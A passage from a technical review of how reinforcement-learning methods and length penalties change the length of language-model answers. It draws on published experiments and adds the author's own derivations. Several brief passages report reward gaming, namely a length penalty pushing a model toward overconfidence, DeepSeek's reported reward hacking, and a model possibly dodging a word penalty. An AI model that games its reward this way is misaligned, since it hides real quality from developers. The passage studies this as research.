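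Lamparth and colleagues also found that a penalty that successfully shortens answers can make a model less accurate and more confident. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a recent reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 56% to 41%. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their levels before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

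They call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that when one biased feature no longer raises the reward, optimisation shifts to others that correlate with it. In this case, a length penalty discourages cautious qualifications, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The experiment supports the first claim more firmly than the second. Shorter answers have less room for qualifications, so stated confidence could rise even if the reward model did not favour it (own observation).

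Penalizing length does not necessarily encourage every feature correlated with shorter responses. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This difference suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery, but measured flattery did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

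Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from a substitution, even if the true quality of every response is known. The same edited reward can have different effects depending on the reference policy, and these appear only in the optimised model's outputs. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in those outputs, along with quality. They found no such measurements of confidence for any of the 30 published repairs they surveyed, so earlier length repairs may have had the same side effect unnoticed.

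## Experiments with correctness rewards

With a learned reward, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training method made answers longer. A correctness reward is a control, because it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one at any length. If answers still get longer, there are three possible reasons. The extra tokens may help the model get answers right. Right answers may happen to be longer than wrong ones to the same question, so that training favours length even where the extra text doesn't help. Or the training method itself may lengthen answers.

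The drift calculation in the section on dividing by length gives predictions to test. Without division by response length, mean length should rise if right answers to a question are longer than wrong ones and fall if they are shorter. With division, wrong answers should also tend to get longer and right ones shorter, and the mean can move either way. The control is imperfect because an answer that hits the token limit usually counts as wrong, so very long answers earn less.

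### Removing the division by length

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with no earlier reinforcement learning, on MATH questions with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, with about the same accuracy. The result was similar for a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining. GRPO increased both the model's accuracy and the length of its answers, which can look like the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

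Division by response length cannot explain why answers grew longer under Dr. GRPO, which removes it, so longer answers must have been useful or at least correlated with being right. The longer wrong answers under GRPO fit the prediction. It is harder to say whether the division also explains GRPO's higher mean length, because averages over many questions do not show how lengths vary among answers to the same question.

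Removing both divisions at once also leaves some doubt about the cause. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales every advantage within a question by the same number, so it cannot change the direction of the drift, but it changes how much each question counts. In a group of eight, the division multiplies the advantages by 3.0 if one answer is right and by 2.0 if four are (own calculation). GRPO therefore gives hard questions more weight, and if answers to hard questions tend to grow, this would add to the mean length.

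### Training with and without wrong answers

If the division lengthens wrong answers, the effect should disappear when the model trains only on right ones. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL in Name Only?* with Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where three or four numbers must be combined by arithmetic to reach a target. They ran GRPO and a simpler procedure that samples answers from the current model, checks them and makes the right ones more likely. One version of the simpler procedure also made wrong answers less likely, with equal weight.

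When the model trained only on right answers, right and wrong answers stayed at similar, roughly constant lengths. When it trained on both, the length of wrong answers first fell and then rose substantially, as it did under GRPO. Accuracy was 53.6% for training only on right answers, compared with 65.9% for training on both and 71.4% for GRPO.

Without division by length, training on wrong answers as well as right ones should not change the average direction of training. Weights of +½ for right answers and −½ for wrong ones equal the 0/1 reward minus a baseline of ½, and a constant baseline does not change the average gradient. With division, by the earlier derivation, training maximises the average of $(R-\tfrac12)/|y|$. The term $-\tfrac12/|y|$ rises as answers get longer, and it is present only because the model trains on wrong answers (own derivation). The experiment therefore fits the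 explanation based on division by length. Samineni and colleagues also blame giving every token in a response the same advantage, but this alone does not bias the gradient of expected reward.

Right answers got slightly longer with GRPO and with training on both kinds, although dividing by response length should shorten them. As the model improves, the puzzles it still fails are probably harder ones that lead to longer attempts, so the average wrong answer could get longer even if its attempts at each puzzle stayed the same length (own observation). This effect would be stronger for the model trained on both kinds, because it solved more puzzles.

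In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on the reasoning models R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B. They computed GRPO's advantages from complete groups, then left either the right or the wrong answers out of the update. They trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, first with a limit of 32,768 tokens and then with 8,192.

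| Trained on | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.8 → 19.2 | 55.3 → 39.3 |
| Right and wrong answers | 36.4 → 32.0 | 54.4 → 51.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 35.0 → 29.7 | 54.9 → 51.0 |
| Right answers only | 34.0 → 30.3 | 49.2 → 47.9 |

The models trained only on wrong answers lost 5.3 and 3.9 points under the tighter limit, and those trained only on right answers lost 3.8 and 1.3. The models trained on wrong answers therefore seem to have needed long answers for more of their successes, as the theory predicts. Mu and colleagues instead take the smaller losses of the models trained on right answers as a sign that right answers help a model fit its training conditions. Both explanations could be true. All the trained models lost far less than the original models, so training under a limit of 8,192 tokens probably affected length more than the choice between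 right and wrong answers did.

### When every answer earns the same reward

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four unsolvable olympiad problems. Every answer earned −0.5, but the answers still grew longer. This is an especially strict control because when the reward never varies, longer answers cannot be useful or correlate with success, so any systematic growth must come from the training method. The reward scheme did not encourage longer answers, since an answer without a boxed result, such as one cut off at 20,000 tokens, would have earned −1.

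PPO should have nothing to learn here if its value network predicts −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues explain that the network's predictions start near zero and that a penalty on changing them slows their adjustment. The predictions are therefore too high, and every answer gets a negative advantage. With division by length, this is enough to lengthen answers. If the prediction is 0.1 too high and lengths of 100 and 300 tokens are equally likely, the drift is +0.033 (own calculation). But PPO's $\lambda$, set to 0.95, also favours longer answers when the predictions are too high, even without division by length.

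Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would remove the second effect. Fatemi and colleagues tried this on the four olympiad problems, but the value network's targets began to grow exponentially around step 100, although the reward stayed at −0.5. Training was too unstable for this run to distinguish between the two explanations. The original run shows that PPO as commonly implemented can lengthen answers without any reward for doing so, at least for one model on four problems.

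On four olympiad problems that the same model could not solve, however, GRPO soon led to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. The plot's caption refers to the minimum response length, so typical answers may have shrunk less. When all rewards in a group are equal, all advantages are zero and only the KL term remains. Fatemi and colleagues think the outputs probably shrank because shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty.

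That explanation does not match GRPO's loss. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference policy, so the KL penalty and its gradient are zero at every length. GRPO also averages the penalty over tokens, so a long answer is not penalised more than a short one with the same divergence per token. Something else must have changed the model first, possibly the Adam optimiser they used, which divides gradients by their recent size and can turn rounding errors into full-sized steps (own observation). Even then, the KL term should have pulled the model back towards its original, much longer answers. The result is unexplained, and I would not use it as evidence that a KL penalty shortens answers.

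Groups with equal rewards are common in ordinary training too. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem, only 46.9% of the problems in one popular dataset and 27.1% in another had both right and wrong answers. But in a large batch, these mixed groups still provide a learning signal, whereas Fatemi and colleagues' four problems provided none.

### Correctness rewards that shorten answers

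The same kind of reward can make answers shorter on problems that the model sometimes solves. Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on three sets of four AIME problems, with initial solve rates of 38%, 25% and 16%. Accuracy rose and length fell on all three sets with both PPO and GRPO. The theory predicts this if correct answers to a problem are shorter than incorrect ones, which is plausible for a model that often runs on without reaching a solution.

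They then trained the 1.5B and 7B models with PPO on just eight MATH problems and tested them more widely:

| Test | 1.5B: accuracy (%) | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy (%) | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
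| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Without any length penalty, answers became 54% shorter for the smaller model and 40% shorter for the larger one, averaged over the four tests. Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved or improved, but the improvement comes entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the three mathematics tests, both models lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points. The researchers also selected checkpoints that gave short answers, as long as accuracy remained reasonable.

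Liu and colleagues' base model wrote longer answers as it learned, whereas these reasoning models started with very long answers and shortened them. A correctness reward can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending partly on what the starting model's correct and incorrect answers are like.

### Comparing averaging rules

The theory also predicts that the division should matter most when answers to the same question vary widely in length.

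Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared GRPO, which averages the loss within each response, with DAPO, which averages it over all tokens. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging within each response made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. Training was stable on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

Answer lengths vary much more in Qwen3-1.7B-Base than in the distilled model. In the first ten training steps, the standard deviation of lengths for the same prompt was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled model. If lengths follow a log-normal distribution and are unrelated to correctness, the division lengthens wrong answers at a rate proportional to the square of this ratio, so the effect should be about six times as strong in the base model at the same accuracy (own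 calculation). This experiment matches the theory more closely than the others here because the theory correctly predicts both the direction of the effect and the difference between the models.

Huang and colleagues tested these two rules and their own Balanced Aggregation, which averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, keeping everything else in training the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the last step.

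| Training data and model | Within each response (%) | Over all tokens (%) | Balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Averaging over all tokens had the largest drop from its peak to the last step in all four settings, and the balanced rule had the best final accuracy in three. Huang and colleagues link these results to response length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which makes averaging within each response more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger length gap between its long wrong answers and shorter right ones, which strengthens the sign–length coupling in averaging over all tokens.

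Huang and colleagues also found that the training loss stayed well above zero when they averaged over all tokens, but near zero under the other two rules. This difference follows from arithmetic alone, because wrong answers contributed more tokens. They present it as confirmation of a bias, but it does not show that the gradient pointed in the wrong direction. They also do not report mean length under each rule, so their experiment tests the effect on accuracy but not the predicted drift in length.

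### A task that needs long outputs

The right answer length is unclear in most mathematics experiments, but for a model that lists every object in an image, it depends on the number of objects. Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model of this kind in *Falcon Perception-HD*. The reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false detection. A complete output for a crowded image can exceed 30,000 tokens, and a less complete one can be ten times shorter.

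They replaced GRPO's division by response length with division by a constant, arguing that the original division favours short outputs and so discourages the model from finding more objects. They present no comparison run that keeps the original division.

The drift calculation does not support their argument in the simplest case. If an incomplete output of 3,000 tokens and a complete one of 30,000 are equally likely, and the complete one earns $\Delta$ more reward, mean length rises at a rate of $0.41\Delta$ without the division (rescaled by the mean length, as before) and $1.24\Delta$ with it (own calculation). The short output scores below average, so the division makes the penalty on its tokens especially strong. The constant divisor may instead have helped because GRPO's division would weaken the penalty on long outputs full of duplicates.

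Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of objects the model marked per crowded image from 182 to 156 and raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, from 71.9 to 80.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images raised the number of marked objects to 248, with many duplicates. On images with more than 300 objects, reinforcement learning raised the F1 score from 55.9 to 77.3. The model learned to continue where objects remained and to stop repeating itself, as a reward for correctness should encourage.

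The part of the network that chooses text tokens also decides when the output ends. When the researchers sampled its choices during training instead of always taking the most probable token, the average score rose from 57.8 to 58.2. They attribute this small gain to better stopping decisions.

### Uneven clipping and repeated updates

GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens, can have a stronger effect on length. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings. Answers got longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. LUSPO, their version of GSPO without the division by response length, prevented this shortening.

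On text-only mathematics problems, they compared GSPO and LUSPO with two other models:

| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Mean tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| | AIME 2024 (%) | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| | AIME 2025 (%) | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Mean tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| | AIME 2024 (%) | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| | AIME 2025 (%) | 59.2 | 76.3 |

Answers were 51% and 63% longer with LUSPO (own calculation), and accuracy was higher on every test. The reward also included a bonus for correct formatting and a penalty close to the token limit, but these were the same for both methods. Removing the division made answers longer on average here, whereas it made wrong answers shorter in Liu and colleagues' GRPO experiment, and the theory allows for both results.

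The division alone cannot explain why GRPO and GSPO moved in opposite directions, because the two have the same gradient on the first update of each batch. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to uneven clipping in later updates, as described earlier. Their GSPO clipping limits allowed a response's ratio to rise by 0.0025 but fall by only 0.002. This asymmetry fits the drift calculation, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. They do not report a GSPO run with equal limits, which would test the explanation directly.

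Adding harder mathematics problems to the image questions made answers under GSPO grow instead of shrink. Clipping alone therefore does not cause a collapse on every dataset.

Nohara and colleagues also found that the length trend changed with the update schedule. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's default batches of 512 prompts, split into updates of 32, and both length and accuracy began to fall. With batches of 64 and a single update per batch, length rose steadily and accuracy remained stable. In the first setup, the token probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software also increasingly diverged. Liu, Yin and colleagues' explanation for GSPO does not directly apply here, because DAPO averages over all tokens. The two setups also differed in batch size, so the number of updates may not be the only cause, but the results show that length trends can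 depend on settings unrelated to the reward.

### Length penalties on correct answers

A developer who wants shorter answers can add a length penalty to the correctness reward. Nohara and colleagues compared several such methods with the same training setup. RLOO-LP, by Arora and Zanette, lowers the reward of right answers only:

$$R=\mathbf{1}_{\text{right}}\Big(1-\alpha\,\sigma\Big(\frac{|y|-\mu}{s}\Big)\Big)$$

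Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of right answers to the same question. With $\alpha=1$, a right answer earns 0.73 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.27 if it is one standard deviation longer (own calculation). A wrong answer earns 0, so giving up never earns more than answering correctly. Because the formula measures length relative to other right answers to the same question, right answers to hard questions do not automatically lose more reward for being long.

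A newer method, ALP, subtracts a charge per token from every answer and makes the charge larger on easy questions:

$$R=\mathbf{1}_{\text{right}}-\beta_{\mathrm{len}}\,|y|\,\max\big(\text{accuracy},\,1/G\big)$$

Here $\beta_{\mathrm{len}}$ is the penalty strength, accuracy is the share of right answers to the question, and $G$ is the number of samples, 16 in these experiments. With $\beta_{\mathrm{len}}=0.0001$, another 1,000 tokens increase the penalty by 0.1 on a question the model always solves and by about 0.006 on one it solves once in 16 attempts (own calculation). The third method, DRPO, gives shorter right answers more weight in the loss while still encouraging every right answer.

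Nohara and colleagues varied the strength of each penalty to produce models with a wide range of average response lengths. On R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, all three methods gave a similar curve on four mathematics tests. Accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. They tested only ALP on two code benchmarks and found the same pattern.

The best trade-off was on AIME 2024, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens under its best ALP setting, compared with 19.5% and more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. With Qwen3-1.7B, however, the unpenalised model matched or slightly beat the best ALP setting on most tests.

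On AIME 2025, the hardest test, accuracy fell as answers got shorter throughout the measured range. From the longest answers to the shortest, it dropped from 35.6% to 27.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 21.5% to 13.3% for Qwen3-4B-Base. One reason may be that these problems need more reasoning. ALP also penalizes wrong answers for their length, which could train a model to stop reasoning early.

Cut-off answers do not explain most of the decline in accuracy at great length, since raising the test limit for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens barely changed the curve. To look for another cause, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. As length increased, the most common answer was usually right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers stopped rising, but individual answers differed from the most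 common one more often. Extra length can therefore contain useful reasoning even when it lowers average accuracy, and a developer who takes a majority vote over several answers may want a smaller length penalty than one who samples a single answer.

Training only on short answers does not reliably replace a penalty. GFPO samples a large group of answers and trains on a selected part of it. Nohara and colleagues used it to train on the shortest 8 of 16 answers and expected shorter outputs, but both models they tried wrote longer answers than under DAPO. They suspect that the models never learn to avoid long wrong answers because the selection discards them. This fits the drift calculation, in which ordinary training shortens answers if wrong ones tend to be longer, because it makes the long failures less likely. GFPO removes many of those failures from the update.

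## Observations of training runs and released models

Most of the controlled experiments used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose growing answers prompted much of that research, has 671 billion parameters. Observing such a run shows what happens at full scale, but the causes are hard to separate because several things changed during the run.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The company DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, starting directly from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response grew steadily longer.

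DeepSeek's developers conclude that the model taught itself to solve problems with "more thinking time". They counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek reduced the anthropomorphic language in response to peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but kept the conclusion about thinking time.

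The paper attributes the growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation, but this is hard to reconcile with the change at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536 and both length and accuracy jumped as a result. Part of such a jump requires no learning. If a tenth of the answers had been hitting the old limit and now ran to the new one, the average length would rise by about 3,300 tokens with the same policy (own calculation). The spikes in the use of "wait" also came around this time.

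Liu and colleagues add that the base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in its answers to MATH questions. They also sampled 100 answers per question from R1-Zero and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. In nearly half the cases, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. This is weak evidence that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect more when an attempt is going badly (own observation).

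Their rival explanation is that GRPO's division by response length contributed to the growth. That depends on how DeepSeek's code averaged over tokens, which the paper leaves unclear. The printed objective doesn't divide by length and uses one probability ratio for the whole response. But the paper warns that a low clipping limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens, which suggests that each token has its own ratio. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* has both per-token ratios and division by length, so the newer formula may be shorthand for it.

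Liu and colleagues also measured answers to 500 MATH questions before and after the training. Lengths are in characters, and the growth factors are own calculations:

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Division by length should make wrong answers grow relative to correct ones, as it did in several of the controlled experiments. Here both grew by the same factor. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out answers that were cut off. Training also corrected most of the wrong answers, so those that remain probably come from harder questions. Because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer, a tendency to write longer wrong answers could also have spread to correct ones. Still, the division alone would have shortened the correct answers, so something else must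 have contributed to the eightfold increase.

The KL penalty probably had little influence on length in this run. DeepSeek's developers suggest, as Ye and colleagues do, that PPO's KL penalty may keep responses from growing. But they trained R1-Zero with GRPO, gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps. A divergence of 10 nats would reduce the reward by 0.01 points (own calculation), and each replacement reset the divergence to zero.

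DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models are better evidence that length can grow without being useful. Responses from models with 7 and 16 billion parameters got longer but became repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not meaningfully improve. Size alone does not explain this, since another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after similar training, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-tuned version.

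### Why wrong answers are longer

To support their argument that the loss drives length, Fatemi and colleagues compare the lengths of correct and incorrect answers from four models. The table gives mean tokens, with correct answers first:

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
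| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Incorrect answers are longer than correct ones in every cell, from 6% longer to more than three times as long. However, differences in difficulty between questions could produce such gaps on their own. Suppose that 85% of questions are easy and 15% are hard. A model uses 3,200 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% of them right, and it uses 14,300 tokens on each hard question and gets 15% of them right. Within each group, correct and incorrect answers are equally long. Overall, though, its correct answers average about 3,500 tokens and its incorrect ones about 11,500 (own calculation), which are almost exactly the figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH500.

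Difficulty has a large effect on length. The same model's correct answers were more than twice as long on AIME as on MATH500. DeepSeek tested its later model, DeepSeek-R1, on 366 competition problems from 2024. The number of thinking tokens it needed to reach correct answers rose from under 7,000 on the simplest problems to over 18,000 on the hardest. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest difficulty as the reason for the gap in R1-Zero's answers.

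The first two rows of the table are also poor evidence about reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models without it. It trained them to imitate about 800,000 examples, and for reasoning problems it kept only responses with correct answers. No loss had ever acted on these models' own wrong answers, so such a loss cannot have made those answers longer (own observation).

Failure may also make answers longer. Fatemi and colleagues describe "deadends", from which a model is unlikely to reach the correct answer and often repeats itself endlessly or wanders off the problem. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, but not the effect of failure on length. This comparison would be possible for many questions in their sample, which has eight answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to each MATH500 question (own calculation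 from the sample counts).

### Length in other training runs

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO with a 0/1 correctness reward to ten base models. Accuracy rose in all ten, and response length rose in nine. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses, for example, grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 iterations.

Longer answers reflected different changes in different models. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers that verified a result or backtracked rose from almost zero to about half. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already did this before training, and their behavior changed little, although their answers got somewhat longer. Mistral-7B produced incoherent text in mixed languages and often reached the token limit. Its average accuracy still rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, so a plot of accuracy and length would have suggested that training was succeeding.

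Zeng and colleagues discovered the problem with Mistral-7B because they logged both the share of answers that were cut off and the average length of answers that stopped normally. For most models, the share stayed below 5% while the average rose, so those models were not simply failing to stop. Developers need both numbers because the average excludes cut-off answers and can therefore understate how much longer answers have become. Suppose three answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the limit is 4,000, and all three become 50% longer. The third is now cut off, so the average rises by only 12.5% (own calculation).

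The format reward may also have influenced R1-Zero. In the same experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that a strict format reward limits exploration and often leads to overthinking, and half of R1-Zero's reward was for format.

Responses in runs with correctness rewards do not generally grow until they reach the length limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that response length settled at about 9,000 tokens in Light-R1, with a limit of 24,000, and at about 5,000 in DAPO, with a limit of 16,000. This fits the theory that an undiscounted correctness reward does not favour length for its own sake, though DAPO's soft penalty near the limit may also have kept some answers shorter.

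Length can also fall while accuracy rises. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports this for an instruction-tuned vision-language model, whose answers became short and trivial during training. A reward for length, added to encourage reasoning, made the answers substantially longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### What developers disclose about length

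DeepSeek took several precautions when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for general use, partly with a reward model for helpfulness. It trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and the preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset. The reward model judged only the final summary, so a longer chain of reasoning could not directly earn a higher helpfulness score. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In the paper's example of reward hacking, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell, but the paper does not attribute this to length.

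Comparable average lengths are a weaker safeguard than the balancing that Singhal and colleagues used. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer in nine pairs and 900 tokens shorter in the tenth, the average lengths are equal, but the longer response is still preferred in 90% of pairs. A reward model could learn to favour length from such data.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example, a concision penalty. Mellum2 has two versions, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. To keep the direct version from slipping into long reasoning, the developers penalised words typical of reflection, in three tiers that became stricter as the words accumulated. They exempted the reasoning version's mathematics answers. Near the end of training, the direct version averaged 0.6 such words per mathematics answer with the penalty and 7.3 without it.

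The penalty targets words, but it probably shortened the answers too. The report also gives the frequencies per 1,000 characters, which were 0.21 with the penalty and 0.75 without. Dividing the counts by these frequencies gives answers of roughly 2,900 characters with the penalty and 9,700 without (own calculation, approximate because averages of ratios can differ from ratios of averages). If the answers did get shorter, a developer can reduce length considerably without putting length in the reward. A model could in principle satisfy the same penalty by using different words to reflect.

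For released models, token counts are most useful alongside accuracy on the same questions. On the 366 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 but barely improved accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's longer responses came with much higher accuracy, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison doesn't show how many of the 8,793 tokens were necessary. DeepSeek acknowledges that its model still overthinks simple questions.

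DeepSeek also says that DeepSeek-R1 learned to adjust its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, using fewer than 100 tokens on a question like "1+1=?". But before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek prepared deliberately concise worked answers to simple sums of this kind, so the model may have learned the short answers by imitation (own observation).

Prices are a poor substitute for token counts as a measure of response length. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen exponentially, but answers could have become longer over the same period if the price per token fell faster than their length grew.

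### Records that could identify a cause

A plot of average length against training steps, like the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, could reflect useful reasoning, a biased loss or a changed token limit. We propose the following records, which could help tell these explanations apart.

Developers could measure length at fixed quality by tracking response length on questions that the model already answers reliably. DeepSeek had suitable data, since R1-Zero's accuracy on the three easiest levels of MATH quickly reached 90% to 95% and then stayed there. If its answers to those questions kept growing for thousands of steps, the extra tokens added little or no accuracy. If only its answers to harder questions grew, DeepSeek's interpretation would be more convincing.

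Comparing the lengths of correct and wrong answers is informative only within the same question. Sampling several answers to the same questions from each checkpoint would show whether wrong answers grow longer while correct ones do not. Logs should also include the share of answers cut off at the length limit, especially around a change in that limit. When the limit was raised at step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, that share would help to distinguish longer reasoning from answers that the old limit had been cutting off.

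To find where the growth in length starts, developers could run each saved version of the model over the same set of finished responses and record the probability of the EOS token at the end of every sentence. If that probability falls after the final answer, the model has become more likely to add unnecessary text. If it stays the same there but the model's own responses still get longer, the growth comes from earlier choices, such as trying a second method. Models like DeepSeek-R1 close their reasoning with a separate marker and emit the EOS token only after the answer, so developers should record the probability of that marker too.

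The same answers can imply opposite length trends under different averaging rules, as the drift calculation showed. A developer who records the rule and the length and reward of every sampled answer can calculate the predicted drift for each question and compare it with the actual change in length over the next few updates. If answers grow much faster than predicted, the cause is probably something else, such as clipping, a changed token limit or the influence of other questions through shared parameters.
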